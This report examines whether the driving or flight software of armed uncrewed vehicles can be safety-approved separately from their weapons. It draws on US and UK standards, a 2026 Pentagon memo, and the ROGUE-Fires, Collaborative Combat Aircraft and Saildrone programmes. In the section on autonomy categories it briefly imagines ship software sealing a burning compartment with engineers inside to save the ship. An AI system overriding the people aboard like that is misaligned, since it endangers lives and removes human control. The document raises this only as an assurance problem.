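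The reply works only for needs that somebody has written down, not for a danger that no supplier has imagined. If nobody thinks of smoke, no module has a goal about it, and a case with no diamonds left may look finished. A tidy set of contracts could even make reviewers less suspicious. This is why Bate and Kelly insist that combined effects need their own modules and warn against confusing modular reasoning with independent behaviour.

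Recording a gap in a safety case doesn't close it. The Nimrod's safety case listed the fire hazard, but the aircraft XV230 was still lost. The truck's safety authority could guard against this by refusing to sign the safety case while any goal lacks support, and by having someone outside the project confirm that the evidence for each closed goal exists.

The case can also be divided by hazard. One team would examine how the driving system, the launcher and the operator's console could contribute to hitting a soldier. Kelly thinks this makes the safety argument easier to understand but may be hard to organise, since a single hazard can involve several companies. A workable compromise is to keep the six modules and assign each serious hazard to a named person in the army, who checks all six modules for it. That person needs access to both suppliers' evidence, and the army has to secure that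 access in the purchase contracts before either firm starts work.

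## What do military safety rules require when vehicle and weapon are combined?

American and British safety rules let an army examine a driving system on its own, but also require someone to judge the armed vehicle as a whole. In the United States, how much the suppliers contribute to that judgement depends largely on what the army writes into their contracts.

### Two hazard analyses in one American standard

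The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* divides safety work into numbered tasks that a programme can order from a contractor. The driving supplier can do Task 204, the subsystem hazard analysis, on the driving system alone, looking for failures, software errors and operator mistakes that could make driving dangerous. Task 205, the system hazard analysis, covers the complete design and the interfaces between its parts. Analysts look for failures with a common cause, and for ways the normal operation of one subsystem makes another less safe. A launcher motor that lowers the voltage at the driving computer falls under Task 205, because nothing has failed and neither supplier would find the problem in its own product.

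The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C* listed both tasks under their current numbers in 1993. The 2000 edition dropped the task descriptions, and the 2012 edition restored them as options. If a contract calls for the standard but names no task, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory, according to AcqNotes. The general requirements require the programme to identify and track hazards, but they don't require any particular firm to analyse the combination of vehicle and weapon.

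An army could therefore order Task 204 from both suppliers without ordering Task 205 from anyone. Both suppliers would deliver good analyses and meet their obligations, but nobody would have examined the hazards of combining their products. To avoid this, the army can order Task 205 from the firm that assembles the vehicle and require both suppliers to give that firm their Task 204 results.

The gap is more likely when separate programmes buy the truck and the launcher, because each may treat the other's product as outside its system. The standard makes that hard to defend, because its definition of a system includes all the hardware, software and people needed to perform a function, and launching missiles from the roadside requires the truck. Task 209 covers hazards between separately developed systems, but somebody has to order that task too.

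### How a launcher raises the bar for driving software

The standard also sorts software into categories by how much control it has over dangerous hardware and how much time anything else has to intervene. Engineers combine the category with the severity of the worst possible mishap to decide how closely to examine the software. The table shows the result when a mishap could kill someone, with examples from the cargo truck and its launcher.

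| Category | Role of the software | Example on the truck | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, and nothing else can intervene in time | Steering with no runtime monitor | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but an independent safeguard has time to act | Steering under a runtime monitor | The same as for category 1 |
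| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that another controller must complete, with independent safeguards | Proposing a launch that an operator must confirm | The same, but without the code analysis |
| 4. Influential | Gives the operator safety information that needs no immediate action | Showing "parked" on a display | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no role in safety | Counting delivered pallets | None |

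Fitting the launcher can move driving software up this table even if the code stays the same. On the cargo truck, the "parked" report only informs the operator, so it belongs in category 4. On the launcher truck, fire control lets the launcher rise when it receives the same report, so the report helps to control dangerous hardware. If no independent sensor checks that the truck has stopped, the report belongs in category 1, and the supplier of the driving software must also analyse the software's design and code. A separate wheel sensor would make the truck safer and move the report to category 2, but it wouldn't reduce the analysis required.

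If a supplier of commercial driving software refuses to open its code, the programme may be unable to complete the code analysis required for the most critical software. Under the standard, engineers must record that software's contribution to system risk as high if the required work is left unfinished. Under the department's 5000-series instructions, which AcqNotes cites on who may accept risk, a programme manager can accept low and medium risks and a programme executive officer accepts serious ones. Only the service's acquisition executive, one of its most senior officials, can accept high risks. The people who will use the system must also formally agree to serious and high risks. A missing code analysis can therefore move a routine approval to the acquisition executive.

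The code analysis suits conventional software better than learned software. An engineer who reads a neural network's code can check how it multiplies numbers, but not whether it recognises a soldier in tall grass. For the learned parts of the driving system, the army needs evidence about data and performance of the kind AMLAS produces, which the 2012 table doesn't require.

### What the 2021 precepts add

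The Department of Defense's 2021 guide to unmanned systems supplements the standard with short recommended rules, called precepts. A programme may depart from a precept if it records its engineering reasons and gets approval from the official who accepts the resulting risk.

The precept on reused parts is the most relevant to separate assurance. It calls for every component, including commercial products and upgrades, to be assessed within the whole system. Parts that a programme has shown to be safe in one application "cannot be assumed safe in another application", and the department pays particular attention to their interfaces. It recommends testing the integrated system from end to end whenever it contains reused parts. Besides Ariane 5, the department gives the example of a research aircraft whose flight computer crashed on the ground the day before a flight because code with no safety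 role had overwritten safety-related data. The depth of assessment should match how critical the component is, so less critical components need less assessment.

Three other precepts describe what the armed vehicle as a whole must do:

- Before an operation, whoever controls the vehicle should verify that it is in "a known and intended state".
- The design should "prevent unintended release and/or initiation and firing" of weapons.
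- The vehicle should change modes safely and "prevent hazardous system mode combinations or transitions".

The truck can't meet the first precept if fire control reports "locked" and the driving system reports "parked" but nobody sees both reports. The operator needs one display that combines them, so the army has to specify that display for the whole vehicle.

To prevent unintended firing, the department recommends at least two separate messages, arm and fire, in the right order. A distinct action by the controller should produce each one, and the vehicle should not be able to generate both itself. Suppose random interference produces one false arm message and one false fire message in every 10,000 hours, and an arm command expires after 10 seconds, which is 1/360 of an hour. A false fire message then follows a false arm message in time at a rate of

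0.0001 × 0.0001 × 1/360 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour,

or about once in 36 billion hours. Now suppose that a software fault causes the false arm messages, and that one time in 100 it sends a fire message as well. The rate rises to 0.0001 × 0.01, or once in a million hours, which is 36,000 times as often. The two messages protect people only if no single fault can produce both. The army therefore has to show that the driving computer, which sits on the same network as fire control, can't send either of them. The driving supplier never had to consider this for the cargo truck.

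Under the precept on modes, the vehicle should power up with its propulsion off and its weapon disabled "to prevent uncommanded movement and firing". It should reject any command that isn't valid in its current state and tell the operator. It should normally verify that it is safe before changing mode, but it may skip that check if the new mode is safer. The truck can therefore make an emergency stop while the launcher's status is unknown, but it has to wait until the status is known before moving off. Writing such rules requires deciding which of two modes is safer, which for an armed truck may depend on where it is.

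The department also has a precept that if an operator can switch a vehicle's autonomous functions on and off, the programme should assess the safety-critical functions for every combination of capabilities. In the guide's example, engineers remove the remote-control function from an uncrewed aircraft. That function also checked all incoming communications, so a corrupted message now gets through and the aircraft fails. If the truck has five functions that an operator can switch independently, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and adding a launcher with two more raises the total to 2⁷ = 128.

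Some of the guide's advice supports separation. The department recommends isolating AI functions from each other and from conventional software, partly so that engineers can verify the conventional software independently. For example, a ground vehicle's stability checks could run on a different processor from its learned navigation. The department also recommends keeping AI away from the circuits that release or ignite a weapon. An army that follows this advice will have a narrower interface between driving and firing, and therefore less to examine when either changes. It also can't use a single learned model that both drives and fires.

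### The boards that review weapons

American weapons also need a safety review by specialists outside the programme. The Department of Defense has mandatory design standards for munitions, weapons, lasers and the equipment that carries and releases stores. Each service has its own body that checks compliance, such as the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board and the Air Force's Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board. A Joint Weapon Safety Review Board reviews programmes shared by several services.

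Part of a weapon's safety evidence can be reused when the weapon is put on another vehicle, just as part of the driving evidence can. For example, a missile's fuze, the device that sets off its warhead, might have a built-in safety feature that keeps it from arming until it senses the sustained acceleration of a launch, say 10 g for half a second. A pothole may jolt the missile at 10 g but only for a hundredth of a second, so the fuze stays safe on any truck whose jolts are that short. Reviewers can examine the fuze once and then compare each new vehicle's jolts with that limit.

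The firing circuit is harder to approve in advance. The department recommends isolating the vehicle's power from the weapon until the controller intends to fire. Reviewers can't confirm this isolation from the launcher alone, because the truck supplies the power and its wiring may run beside the launcher's. A weapon board therefore needs drawings and test results from the truck's maker, and sometimes from the supplier of the driving system.

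### The 2026 rule against repeating a review

A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone equipment, signed by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 28 September 2026, tells the services to reuse weapon safety reviews of that equipment. Once reviewers have examined a system in one configuration and for one use, no service is to review it again "unless a material change creates a new risk". The Pentagon released the memorandum on 2 October with a summary that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted.

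This approval is conditional, and its reach depends on how the conditions are worded. Suppose a board approves an anti-drone gun on a parked truck that guards a base. If another service buys the same truck and gun for the same job, it can't demand a second review. If the army wants the gun to fire while the truck drives in a convoy, the use case is different and the rule against a second review doesn't apply. A new release of the driving software is less clear-cut. It changes the configuration, but the army might argue that the change isn't material or creates no new risk.

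The published summary doesn't define a material change. Taken literally, "new risk" would also exclude a change that makes a known risk worse, such as a heavier gun mount that doubles the chance of a rollover. A safety authority could sensibly count a large increase as a new risk, but a unit in a hurry could decide that it isn't one.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose each software release lengthens the truck's stopping distance by 3 per cent, which nobody considers material. After eight releases, the distance has grown by about 27 per cent (1.03⁸ ≈ 1.27), and a truck that stopped within 20 metres now needs more than 25. Engineers will notice this only if they compare each release with the version the board reviewed, not with the release before it.

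The memorandum's rule on sharing approvals goes further. As ExecutiveGov reports it, when another service or agency has already cleared a component, configuration, test result or safety measure, approvers must use that documentation to speed up their own decision. Because the rule includes components, an army could present an earlier clearance of a driving system or gun mount when it seeks approval for a new combination. This is consistent with the 2021 precept on reused parts, because the memorandum requires approvers to use the old evidence but doesn't oblige them to accept it as proof about a different vehicle.

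The procedure puts more pressure on reviewers who want to refuse than on those who approve. Approvers must treat delay as an operational risk, and must send a signed explanation of any refusal to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation. If an approver doesn't act within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. Where tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, approvers are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals. A reviewer who is unsure whether a change is material therefore has reasons to decide it isn't. Reviewers can still refuse, because the Pentagon states that the memorandum doesn't authorise compromising the safety of the public or service members.

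Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that the task force will also collect technical data, common hazard assessments and approved safety measures for use in all weapon safety reviews of counter-drone systems. It will coordinate the reviews with a manager for all unmanned systems, a post that the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* created in June 2026. A shared record could help with the problem that Nimrod XV230 exposed, where a warning about one version of an aircraft led to no action on another. The record will help a supplier of driving AI only if it specifies the vehicle, software version and use that each assessment covered.

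Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new version removed references to a deputy general counsel for unmanned systems and sent completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser. The article reports no change to the rule on safety reviews.

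### Contracts and duty holders in Britain

The British defence ministry writes its main safety management standard, Defence Standard 00-056, into contracts. The standard requires the contractor to identify the hazards of what it supplies, reduce the risks and provide the evidence for a safety case. The contractor can largely choose its own methods, so the standard is easy to apply to a driving system alone. But the contractor is responsible only for what its contract covers, so the ministry has to make someone responsible for the whole armed truck, much as an American programme has to order Task 205.

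Since November 2024, the ministry has also had a directive on dependable artificial intelligence, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, which adds to the existing safety rules. It applies to AI throughout defence, whether or not a weapon is involved, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI. A driving system for the cargo truck would therefore come under JSP 936 even without a launcher, and adding one would give those officers more to consider.

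Britain differs most from the United States in who accepts the risk. After Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on the Nimrod, the armed forces made named commanders, called duty holders, personally accountable for risks to life. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in the Royal Navy. The organisations in charge of platforms and equipment write safety cases to show that a ship or weapon is "safe to operate", and the Naval Authority certifies them. Training organisations make sure that people can "operate safely". The commanding officer combines the equipment and the people and manages minor risks, while more senior duty holders handle larger ones. Duty holders may also approve a departure from the usual safety rules for military gain.

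Spayne and colleagues draw a comparison with British roads, where a vehicle's test certificate and a driver's licence together assure the car and driver as a team. Military aviation combines the two kinds of assurance in a document called the air system safety case, which a duty holder owns once the aircraft is in service.

Each side of this division covers both driving and weapon. For the launcher truck, an equipment organisation could show in separate assessments that the driving system and the launcher are each safe to operate, and a training organisation could show that the crew operates both safely. The duty holder still accepts a single risk to life, from this crew using this truck with this launcher. Separate evidence can make the duty holder's decision quicker, but the system does not provide for a duty holder who accepts only the risk from driving.

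### Does autonomy need a category of its own?

Spayne and colleagues argue that the British division breaks down as machines take over human decisions. A truck that chooses its own speed near a patrol is making a decision that the driver's licence used to cover. An equipment organisation can certify the brakes but isn't used to assessing judgement, and a training organisation can examine a driver but not a set of training data. Spayne and colleagues propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely", for what neither organisation covers.

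The two kinds of assurance overlap more as autonomy increases. On the paper's scale, a third-degree system works independently in a defined environment, and a person can override it. A fourth-degree system works in an environment with few or no limits and rarely needs an override. The paper presents the two kinds of assurance as separate for a manual system, close together at the second degree, and overlapping at the fourth. The cargo truck, on its fixed route with a remote operator, is a third-degree system. If the army sends it to a new firing site every night, it moves towards the fourth degree because its surroundings are less predictable, even though its software is the same.

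Their method for assuring such a system has eight layers, from single computations to the effect on nearby communities, and six steps, from preparing the organisation to disposal. They want developers to consider every layer at every step, which makes 48 combinations. In one step, developers consider whether the system needs to be autonomous at all, given the cost. A new system would receive only interim accreditation, and would get full accreditation after consistently safe service. The authority could withdraw either at any time. Fire control would fall either within the platform or in the layer for other systems it interacts with, depending on where the developer draws the platform's boundary. The method alone therefore doesn't determine whether the driving system and the weapon can be approved separately.

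The evidence for the third category is preliminary. Spayne and colleagues reviewed the literature and drew on twenty interviews with people from the ministry and industry. Most interviewees confused automated systems, which follow fixed rules, with autonomous ones. This confusion suggests the current rules will be hard to apply consistently, but it doesn't show that a new category would work better. The interviews were anonymous and qualitative, the Royal Navy funded the work as doctoral research, and Spayne is himself a naval weapon engineer. When the paper appeared, the proposed method was still being validated through interviews, and the paper reports no trial on a real system.

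Spayne and colleagues describe the gap more convincingly than they argue for a new category. SACE and AMLAS already offer ways to assess training data and a vehicle's decisions, and an equipment organisation could apply both if it hired people with the right skills. Conventional engineering can also handle part of the problem, because a runtime monitor can be certified in the usual way. For most of what the cargo truck does, the ministry may need data scientists in its existing organisations more than a third certificate. The argument for a new category is stronger when software makes a judgement that no requirement can capture. For example, they imagine a ship's software that seals a burning compartment with engineers inside because it calculates that this will save the ship.

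### What NATO's aircraft code leaves out

Airworthiness rules come closest to a formal approval of a vehicle without its weapon. NATO members use STANAG 4671, an agreed code for fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft that weigh between 150 and 20,000 kilograms and regularly share airspace with other traffic. Its drafters adapted European civil rules for small aeroplanes. Meeting the code is strong evidence that an aircraft's structure, engine, controls and data link are sound.

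The code, as NATO published it in 2009, does not cover carrying or releasing weapons or anything else the aircraft drops in normal use. It also does not cover operating the payload, unless the payload could endanger the aircraft, as a heavy camera could by upsetting its balance. A national authority can approve the aircraft under the code, but that approval is not evidence that the aircraft can safely release anything.

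Releasing a weapon can directly affect navigation. Suppose an aircraft carries a 250-kilogram bomb under each wing, 3 metres from its centreline. When one drops, the other is no longer balanced and rolls the aircraft with a moment of 250 × 9.81 × 3, or about 7,400 newton-metres, which the control system has to correct at once. Flights without weapons don't test that correction. For this reason, the US Air Force certifies particular combinations of aircraft and stores, with limits on speed and manoeuvre for carrying and releasing them. The American airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, which the 2021 guide lists as a reference, also has criteria for fitting weapons.

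The NATO code also excludes "non-deterministic" flight, in which the crew can't predict what the aircraft will do. Flight under a learned planner that chooses its own route could count as this. A drone with such a planner and a releasable weapon would be outside the code on both counts, so a supplier can't use compliance with STANAG 4671 to show that its learned navigation system is ready for an armed aircraft. The supplier can use compliance as evidence about the airframe and about conventional navigation that follows a planned route.

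### Who signs

The American and British systems both require a more senior person to accept a larger risk. In the United States that person works in acquisition, and the future user must also agree to the larger risks, whereas in Britain it is a commander responsible for operating the equipment. The table compares the main decisions.

| Rules | Driving or navigation system | Weapon | Combination |
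|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Programme office accepts the supplier's subsystem analysis | A service or joint safety board reviews it | An acquisition official whose rank matches the remaining risk, with the user's agreement if that risk is serious or high |
| United Kingdom | Equipment organisation, through a safety case | Equipment organisation, through a safety case | Duty holder whose rank matches the risk to life |
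| STANAG 4671 | National airworthiness authority, if the flight is predictable | Outside the code | Outside the code |

If the American truck's weapon can select its own targets, the senior officials named in Directive 3000.09 usually have to approve it as well. The driving supplier accepts none of these risks on the army's behalf, whichever country buys the truck. It is responsible for the accuracy of its evidence and for meeting its contract. If the army leaves a limit out of the contract, such as how quickly a "parked" report must arrive, the army alone may be responsible for it.

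## What have armed uncrewed vehicles shown in practice?

Three American projects provide some evidence of how well separation works on real vehicles, which rules and contracts can't show. The Marine Corps has fielded a missile truck with self-driving software, the Air Force is testing drones that will fight alongside crewed fighters, and an uncrewed boat fired two missiles off Hawaii during a naval exercise in 2026. This section examines what each project separated, what evidence is public, and what happened when the parts came together.

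### A supply convoy's software on a missile truck

The Marine Corps' ROGUE-Fires is the closest real counterpart to the converted cargo truck. Oshkosh Defense builds it from a 4x4 military truck, the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, and leaves out the cab. The vehicle and its launcher for two anti-ship missiles form the main part of NMESIS, a weapon that marines would fire from the shore.

Aliotta (2021), in *Marines adopt Army autonomous software for ROGUE Fires*, reports that the Marines adopted a version of the US Army's Robotic Technology Kernel, a government-owned driving program, for ROGUE Fires. The Army was already using the program in supply convoys, where soldiers drove the first truck and uncrewed trucks followed. According to an Army official, modular kits and common interfaces make it quick and cheap to install on other vehicles. Aliotta doesn't report that the Marines also reused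 any test results or safety approvals. The case therefore shows that an armed force can reuse driving software on an armed vehicle, which is easier than reusing the evidence that the software is safe.

The programme also assigns driving and firing to different people. In Defense One's *Marines say they’re ‘leading the way’ in battlefield autonomy* (2025), a Marine Corps spokeswoman says that an operator in a command vehicle plans the attack and orders the launcher to fire. A launcher travels with that command vehicle and a crewed "leader" vehicle, and six marines can operate all three, according to Naval News' *The Philippines meets its NMESIS in Balikatan exercise* (2026). This keeps the decision to fire away from the driving software, but the truck and the launcher can still affect each other physically.

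The choice of missile can also make separate assurance easier. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes the Navy's ship-based version of the same weapon, which consists of an operator's console, a missile and a launcher. It needs little integration with the ship and no support from it after launch. Assessors have fewer connections to examine with such a weapon than with a gun that the vehicle has to keep aimed, but they still have to account for the shock and smoke of the launch.

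### Installed but not authorised

In May 2025, the NMESIS truck had self-driving software, but marines weren't authorised to use it. The spokeswoman told Defense One that NMESIS was "tele-operated, neither autonomous nor unmanned". The table shows the ways of moving the truck at that time.

| Mode | What controls the truck's path | Authorised in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Towed | The vehicle that pulls it | Yes |
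| Garrison | A person, through a cable | Yes |
| Remote control | A person, by radio | Yes |
| Leader-follower | Software that follows a crewed vehicle | No, planned for 2026 |
| Self-driving | Software that plans its own path | No |

The spokeswoman said that the technology was still maturing and that marines needed training, so the gap doesn't mean the software had failed a test. But it limits what the Marines could learn from having the trucks in service. If six launchers each drove 200 hours in a year under remote control, the Marines would have 1,200 hours of evidence about the brakes, the radio link and the operators, but none about whether the software follows a leader safely.

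In leader-follower mode, a person in the leading vehicle chooses the route and the speed but can't feel how the launcher behind handles. With the figures for the hypothetical truck, a leader with the balance of the cargo version could take a bend with a radius of 15 metres at 40 kilometres an hour. A launcher truck that copied this speed would tip over, because its limit in the same bend is 37 kilometres an hour. The follower therefore needs its own speed limit and a rule for what to do when it falls behind.

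Another problem is that results from one launcher may not hold for several. Naval News' *U.S. Marine Corps Abandons Tomahawk Missiles, Doubles Down on Extended Range NMESIS* (2025) suggests that the next version, Block II, may let one leader guide several launchers and one operator control the fire of several. If each truck follows the one ahead and strays 30 centimetres to the same side, the fourth follower is 1.2 metres off the leader's track. A test with one follower would show only the first 30 centimetres. The experience of six marines looking after one launcher is also weak evidence of how one operator would manage four.

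Public accounts don't show how far the authorised modes had changed by late 2026. Defense Daily's *Oshkosh Anticipates Marines’ Block II ROGUE-Fires Award This Year, Details Autonomy Work* reported, before the order for the new version, that Oshkosh was still working on leader-follower driving. A Marine section chief in the Philippines called NMESIS "an autonomous missile system", Oshkosh calls the truck semi-autonomous, and the defence publisher Janes has described it as essentially a remotely controlled vehicle. None of these descriptions specifies which modes are allowed, and all three could fit the same truck, because its software supports more modes than marines may use.

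### One truck, several payloads

The Marines cancelled one of the weapons they had put on ROGUE-Fires. In 2023 they began to field a version with a single launch tube for Tomahawk cruise missiles, and they received four of a planned 56. Two years later, Naval News reported that the Marine Corps had ended the programme because, according to its budget documents, the system couldn't operate in "austere, expeditionary, littoral environments". NMESIS, which uses the same carrier vehicle, received more money in the same budget.

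This is the clearest official judgement on how a payload affected this vehicle. The launcher evidently fitted the truck, since the Marines formed a unit around it, but the truck carrying it couldn't go where they needed it to. In safety-case terms, the payload had shrunk the operating domain. The published explanation doesn't separate the effects of weight, height, reloading and transport by ship or aircraft, and it doesn't attribute the problem to the driving software. It concerns usefulness more than safety. Even so, an army that had approved the driving system for rough coastal ground couldn't have assumed that the approval still applied to the Tomahawk version.

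Oshkosh still presents easy payload changes as a main advantage. Seapower's *U.S. Marine Corps Expands Autonomous Fires Capability with Oshkosh Defense ROGUE-Fires Block* (2026) reprints the company's announcement of Block 2 orders worth $92 million. The new trucks will have newer driving software from Forterra, support a family of artillery rockets, and allow "rapid swapping" of future weapons. Oshkosh doesn't say how much testing would follow a swap. Block 2 also changes the driving software and the range of weapons together, so if the new truck behaves oddly, either change could be the cause.

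The weapon side has also been changing. According to Marine Corps Times' *This unit will be the next to field the corps ship-killing missile* (2025), marines using the earliest launchers relay data by hand, and the Block I version replaces this with a digital link. Typing introduces errors, and one wrong digit in the third decimal place of a latitude moves a point by between 111 metres and a kilometre. But a person typing a position may also notice that it is absurd, and software on the new link would have to make that check instead. The evidence for the driving system should still hold if the link can't reach the driving computer, which the programme has to demonstrate.

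Another supplier made the opposite exchange, putting different driving software on the same truck. Overland AI (2026) announced that a ROGUE-Fires prototype with its software had driven over mixed terrain for several hours without human intervention. If "several" means five, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6 interventions an hour, or one every 100 minutes. That is far short of the 30,000 hours without a dangerous failure that the cargo truck's army wanted, although most interventions wouldn't have been dangerous failures. The company reports nothing about the launcher, so its result is evidence only about driving.

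In a smaller project, the Marines' experimental laboratory bought 13 uncrewed vehicles from Rheinmetall and planned to add weapons later. In 2025 the firm was preparing to deliver remotely controlled weapon stations for them. Jason Scheib of Rheinmetall told Defense One that the sensors can't always tell tall grass from a wall, so an operator can select a setting that lets the vehicle drive through the grass. The operator then does part of the obstacle detection. If the same operator later has a gun to control, the Marines have to test again whether he still checks the grass before selecting that setting.

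### From six launchers to a battalion

The Marines are fielding NMESIS quickly. *US Marines in Okinawa receive first MADIS, NMESIS platforms* (Simkins, 2026) reports the first deliveries to Okinawa. Four months later, the Marines redesignated an artillery battalion in North Carolina as their first medium missile battalion. *Marine Corps creates first medium missile battalion* (Terrill, 2026) reports that this unit will also receive NMESIS. In 2025, the Marines planned to have 261 systems by 2033.

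Exercises have tested some parts of integration much more than others. In April and May 2026, marines used transport aircraft and landing craft to place NMESIS launchers on three Philippine islands, then simulated launches. Naval News, which watched one of the launchers at work, reported that NMESIS had not yet fired a missile in the Philippines. The exercises give good practice in moving the launcher, setting it up and passing orders. But a simulated launch doesn't shake the sensors or cover them in smoke, so it can't test whether the truck can navigate away after a real launch.

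DOT&E's annual report for 2025 is the most obvious place to look for an independent public finding on NMESIS or ROGUE-Fires, but it contains no such finding and has no chapter on either. Its list of programmes the office oversees includes the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle family and the naval missile system, but not NMESIS, which combines the two. It is unclear from the list whether the truck's entry includes the uncrewed version. The combination may still have been tested, because the office selects programmes by their cost, importance and political interest, and the services run tests of their own.

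According to the report, the office had too little data to judge how well the naval version of the missile damages ships, partly because the Navy had diverted test equipment to NMESIS. The office still needed tests to confirm that the warhead survives the impact and explodes inside the target. Fielding the vehicle and missile together had therefore slowed the collection of evidence about the missile. Any army that wants to reuse a weapon's test record on a second vehicle should first check that the record is complete.

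The office often finds problems when it evaluates whole systems. In the 2025 financial year, it assessed 13 systems for operational suitability, which covers matters such as reliability, safety and training, and rated only three suitable. It also considered the testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations. Reasons for the shortfalls included testing systems that differed from those in the field and fielding systems before operational tests. The systems ranged from rifles to satellite terminals, so the figures don't predict how NMESIS would do.

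### Separating flight from tactics

The Air Force divides the software of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft differently, mainly separating what flies the aircraft from what decides what it should do. These uncrewed jets will accompany crewed fighters, and the prototypes include General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A.

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard, defines the boundary between flight software and mission software. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a set of briefing slides, the aircraft's maker supplies the "flight autonomy", which performs the primary flight functions. A mission autonomy supplier, which can be a different company, writes the software for tactics and other mission-level functions, and the aircraft's maker integrates it into the vehicle. One stated benefit is that A-GRA "minimizes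 airworthiness impacts" when the Air Force introduces a new capability. The slides also describe a companion standard for mission equipment, which calls for strong isolation between flight-critical and mission-critical components so that the Air Force can update software quickly.

The boundary between flight autonomy and mission autonomy falls inside what a truck's supplier would call the driving system. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft stable and carries out turns, while mission autonomy makes tactical decisions such as choosing a position from which to attack. The Air Force can therefore keep the evidence for a narrow set of flight functions that have little to do with any particular attack. However, more of the software has to be examined together with the weapon, including the part that decides where the aircraft goes.

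A payload can still affect the narrow part. In a level turn of radius r at speed v, the wings have to support the aircraft's weight multiplied by

n = √(1 + (v²/gr)²).

At 200 metres a second and a radius of 2,000 metres, n is about 2.3. Suppose the aircraft can take a load of 4 when empty but only 2 with a missile under each wing. If the mission software requests this turn, the flight software should fly a wider one, with a radius of about 2,350 metres. After turning 90 degrees, the aircraft is about 350 metres further forward than the mission software planned, and perhaps in the path of another aircraft. The flight software meets its guarantee to protect the wings, but to prevent the new hazard it also has to send the lower limit to the mission software before the turn is planned.

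Smith (2026), in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*, goes further than the slides and reports that the split lets the Air Force update mission software without affecting airworthiness. That would be true if the flight software kept the aircraft safe whatever the mission software commanded, even if it sent no commands. This would be a strong property, and the public slides offer no evidence for it. Airworthiness is also only part of safety. A new release of mission software could guide an airworthy aircraft carrying live missiles over a town, and someone outside the airworthiness process would have to check for that.

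### What swapping the software proves

The U.S. Air Force announced in February 2026 that it had used A-GRA with mission software from Collins Aerospace on the YFQ-42A and from Shield AI on the YFQ-44A. It said in *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* that this demonstrated that mission software "can be decoupled from specific vehicle hardware".

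The flights provided weaker evidence than the announcement suggests. The Air Force wrote that both suppliers had started semi-autonomous flight tests, but according to Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy*, the YFQ-44A had not yet flown with Shield AI's software, and Anduril expected it to do so "very soon". It later did, and Smith reports that the aircraft switched from Shield AI's program to Anduril's own during one flight. These accounts cover three pairings of software and aircraft, but the same mission software doesn't fly on both aircraft in any of them. That would be the most direct test of whether the software can move from one aircraft to the other.

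The mid-air switch is still impressive because it shows that programs from two competing firms could use the same interface, and that the aircraft kept flying while control passed between them. This is most of what matters to a buyer who fears depending on one supplier.

One successful swap is weak evidence of safety. By the calculation used for the truck's brake tests, one success in one attempt is consistent with a failure rate as high as 95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The engineers also chose when to switch, and switching is harder in the middle of a turn or close to another aircraft, because the new program has to determine what the old one was doing. If that takes three seconds, an aircraft flying at 200 metres a second travels 600 metres controlled only by its flight software. Before relying on swaps in service, the Air Force would need results from many swaps in such conditions,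 with faults injected and the weapons aboard. In its February statement, the Air Force gave no safety results and didn't mention a weapon on either aircraft.

Anduril integrates Shield AI's software into its aircraft but also sells a competing program, so Shield AI has reasons to withhold the assumptions and known failures needed for an integration argument. If the government compares the two sides itself, it will need engineers who can do so. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is on DOT&E's oversight list, so a later annual report may include an independent assessment.

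### A boat that sails itself while people fire

Of the three, the boat has the simplest separation between navigation and weapon. During the Rim of the Pacific 2026 naval exercise, a Saildrone Surveyor launched two Lockheed Martin Joint Air-to-Ground Missiles. According to TechRadar's *Lockheed carries out missile launches directly from a drone boat* (2026), the boat sailed itself while people decided whether to fire, using a separate, remotely operated fire-control system. The US Navy had already fired a larger missile from an uncrewed vessel in 2021, using a launcher in a container.

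Separation seems to have sped up the work. ExecutiveBiz's *Lockheed Martin, Saildrone Demonstrate USV Missile Launch* (2026) reports that the project went from concept to demonstration in six months, using an existing missile and a type of boat already in service. That is the companies' account, and Lockheed had invested $50 million in Saildrone, so both had a reason to stress the speed. Neither article gives measurements of how the boat moved, how the launches affected its navigation, or how accurate the missiles were. Even if both launches went perfectly, two successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78 per cent.

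The boat's motion affects the weapon's aim even when a person decides when to fire. Suppose the boat rolls 10 degrees to each side and takes six seconds for a complete roll, so it goes from level to fully tilted in 1.5 seconds. If the operator's command takes that long to arrive, the launcher may point 10 degrees away from where it pointed when the operator pressed the button. Fire control on the boat can solve this by waiting until the boat is next level, but then a machine chooses the instant of launch, and it needs an accurate measurement of roll. If that measurement comes from the navigation system, navigation updates can affect the weapon, as they did with the truck's heading.

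The companies demonstrated a four-missile launcher in January and fired from a two-missile launcher during the exercise. They plan to put more advanced weapons on a larger Saildrone boat. Existing evidence about the missile's motor and the fire-control software should still apply there, but the boat's roll, its power supply and the heat of the exhaust on its deck will need new tests.

### The missing comparison

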